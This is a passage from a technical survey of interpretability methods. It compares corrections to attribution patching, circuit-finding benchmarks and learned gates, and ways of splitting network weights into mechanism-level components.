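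Zhang and Wang also tried a correction that needs less computation because it uses only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Its errors exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Zhang and Wang therefore regard Kramár and colleagues' fix for attention as incomplete, because it corrects only the step next to the patched query or key, not the response of later layers.

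A serious weakness of the correction is that it takes more computation than the patching it approximates. The curvature term needs one forward and two backward passes, and by Zhang and Wang's accounting the correction must be run separately for each head. Patching a head directly takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. The correction shows where the error comes from, but direct patching is better for getting an accurate figure for one component.

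### Spending a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure some of the components and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, so they patch a small sample that covers both high and low estimates and take the median error. They add this median to the estimate for every unmeasured component. If the errors in a sample of five are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, each unmeasured estimate rises by 0.02, and the one extreme error has no influence. They use the remaining patching runs to measure the components with the largest estimates.

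In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% with 256 measurements per layer, compared with spending the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, it lowered the error by 14% to 18% with about 1% of the neurons measured. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers took the median from the components with the largest estimates instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

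The correction makes the estimated effect sizes more accurate. It adds little for anyone who wants only a short list of important components, because both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma-2-9B.

Errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of heads on some factual prompts and used the errors to correct the estimates of each head's average effect on other prompts, which reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79%. The same correction raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the names task. They had measured only heads with large estimates, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical.

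### Choosing a whole circuit

Many researchers use the estimates to choose a circuit, and an accurate effect for each component does not guarantee a good set. *MIB* tests the set. It keeps a chosen share of the model's connections, from 0.1% to all of them, patches the rest with values from another prompt, and calculates

faithfulness = (circuit − everything patched) / (full model − everything patched)

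where each term is a logit difference. One of the benchmark's scores is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows, and rewards components that help the model give the right answer. The other is the area between the curve and 1, and rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. In the benchmark's first comparison, gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which parts to keep found the best circuits.

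A method can do well on these scores and still estimate the effects of single components inaccurately. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes how slopes pass backward through the softmax and other steps to try to find faithful circuits. When Zhang and Wang used the modified slopes to estimate the effects of individual heads, the estimates were worse than those from plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Relevance patching seems to do well on both the scores and the single-component estimates. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that relevance patching also works well for choosing connections on the benchmark.

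The leading method by late 2026, introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns a gate for each component. The gate mixes the component's activation with its value from the other prompt. Each training step picks a random circuit size, sets the gates to add up to that size, and adjusts the scores that determine the gates so that the model's answer is preserved. The first adjustment is proportional to the activation difference times the gradient, which is taken with all the gates partly closed. In expectation, one full step gives a form of integrated gradients. Further training accounts for how the components work together.

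Their method scored 5.6 on the benchmark's first measure, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. At 5.6, the circuits favor the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that work against that answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and add a second one based on how often small circuits favor the right answer.

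The learned gates also did significantly better than a ranking of components by their exact patching effects. Improving attribution patching could not close this gap, because even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the exact ranking. The exact effects measure what happens when one component is patched and all the others are left intact, whereas a small circuit has to work with most components patched.

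### Splitting up the weights

In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which applies a similar estimate to weights. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, with each component ideally responsible for one mechanism. Only a few components should matter for any given input, and training them requires knowing which ones matter for each input. With 100 components and a million inputs, removing each component in turn would take 100 million forward passes for every round of training.

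Braun and colleagues instead used gradients to estimate the effect of subtracting a component. They multiplied each number in the component by the output's gradient with respect to the corresponding weight, then added up the products to get a first-order estimate. Their method runs the network with only the components that have the largest estimates, and adjusts the components so that the output stays close to the original.

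Errors in the estimates now affect what the method learns. Suppose two components each supply half of a saturated logistic unit's input, like the two hidden units that each contributed 3 in the section on contribution analysis. The estimate for removing either one is close to zero, so the method may drop both, although this halves the output. Training would then change the components to repair the damage caused by this poor choice.

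Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, which replaced the gradient estimates. They regarded gradient attributions as an unreliable guide to the effects of removal, and the earlier method was also sensitive to its settings, including the number of components to keep. The new method trains a small function for each component to predict how far that component can be scaled down on a given input. It then scales many components down by random amounts within the predicted limits, runs the network, and penalizes any change in the output. If the functions wrongly predicted that both components in the example could be removed, some random draws would shrink both at once, and the penalty for the changed output would correct the prediction. Each draw tests many components in one forward pass, so the method can use actual removals without testing every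 component separately.
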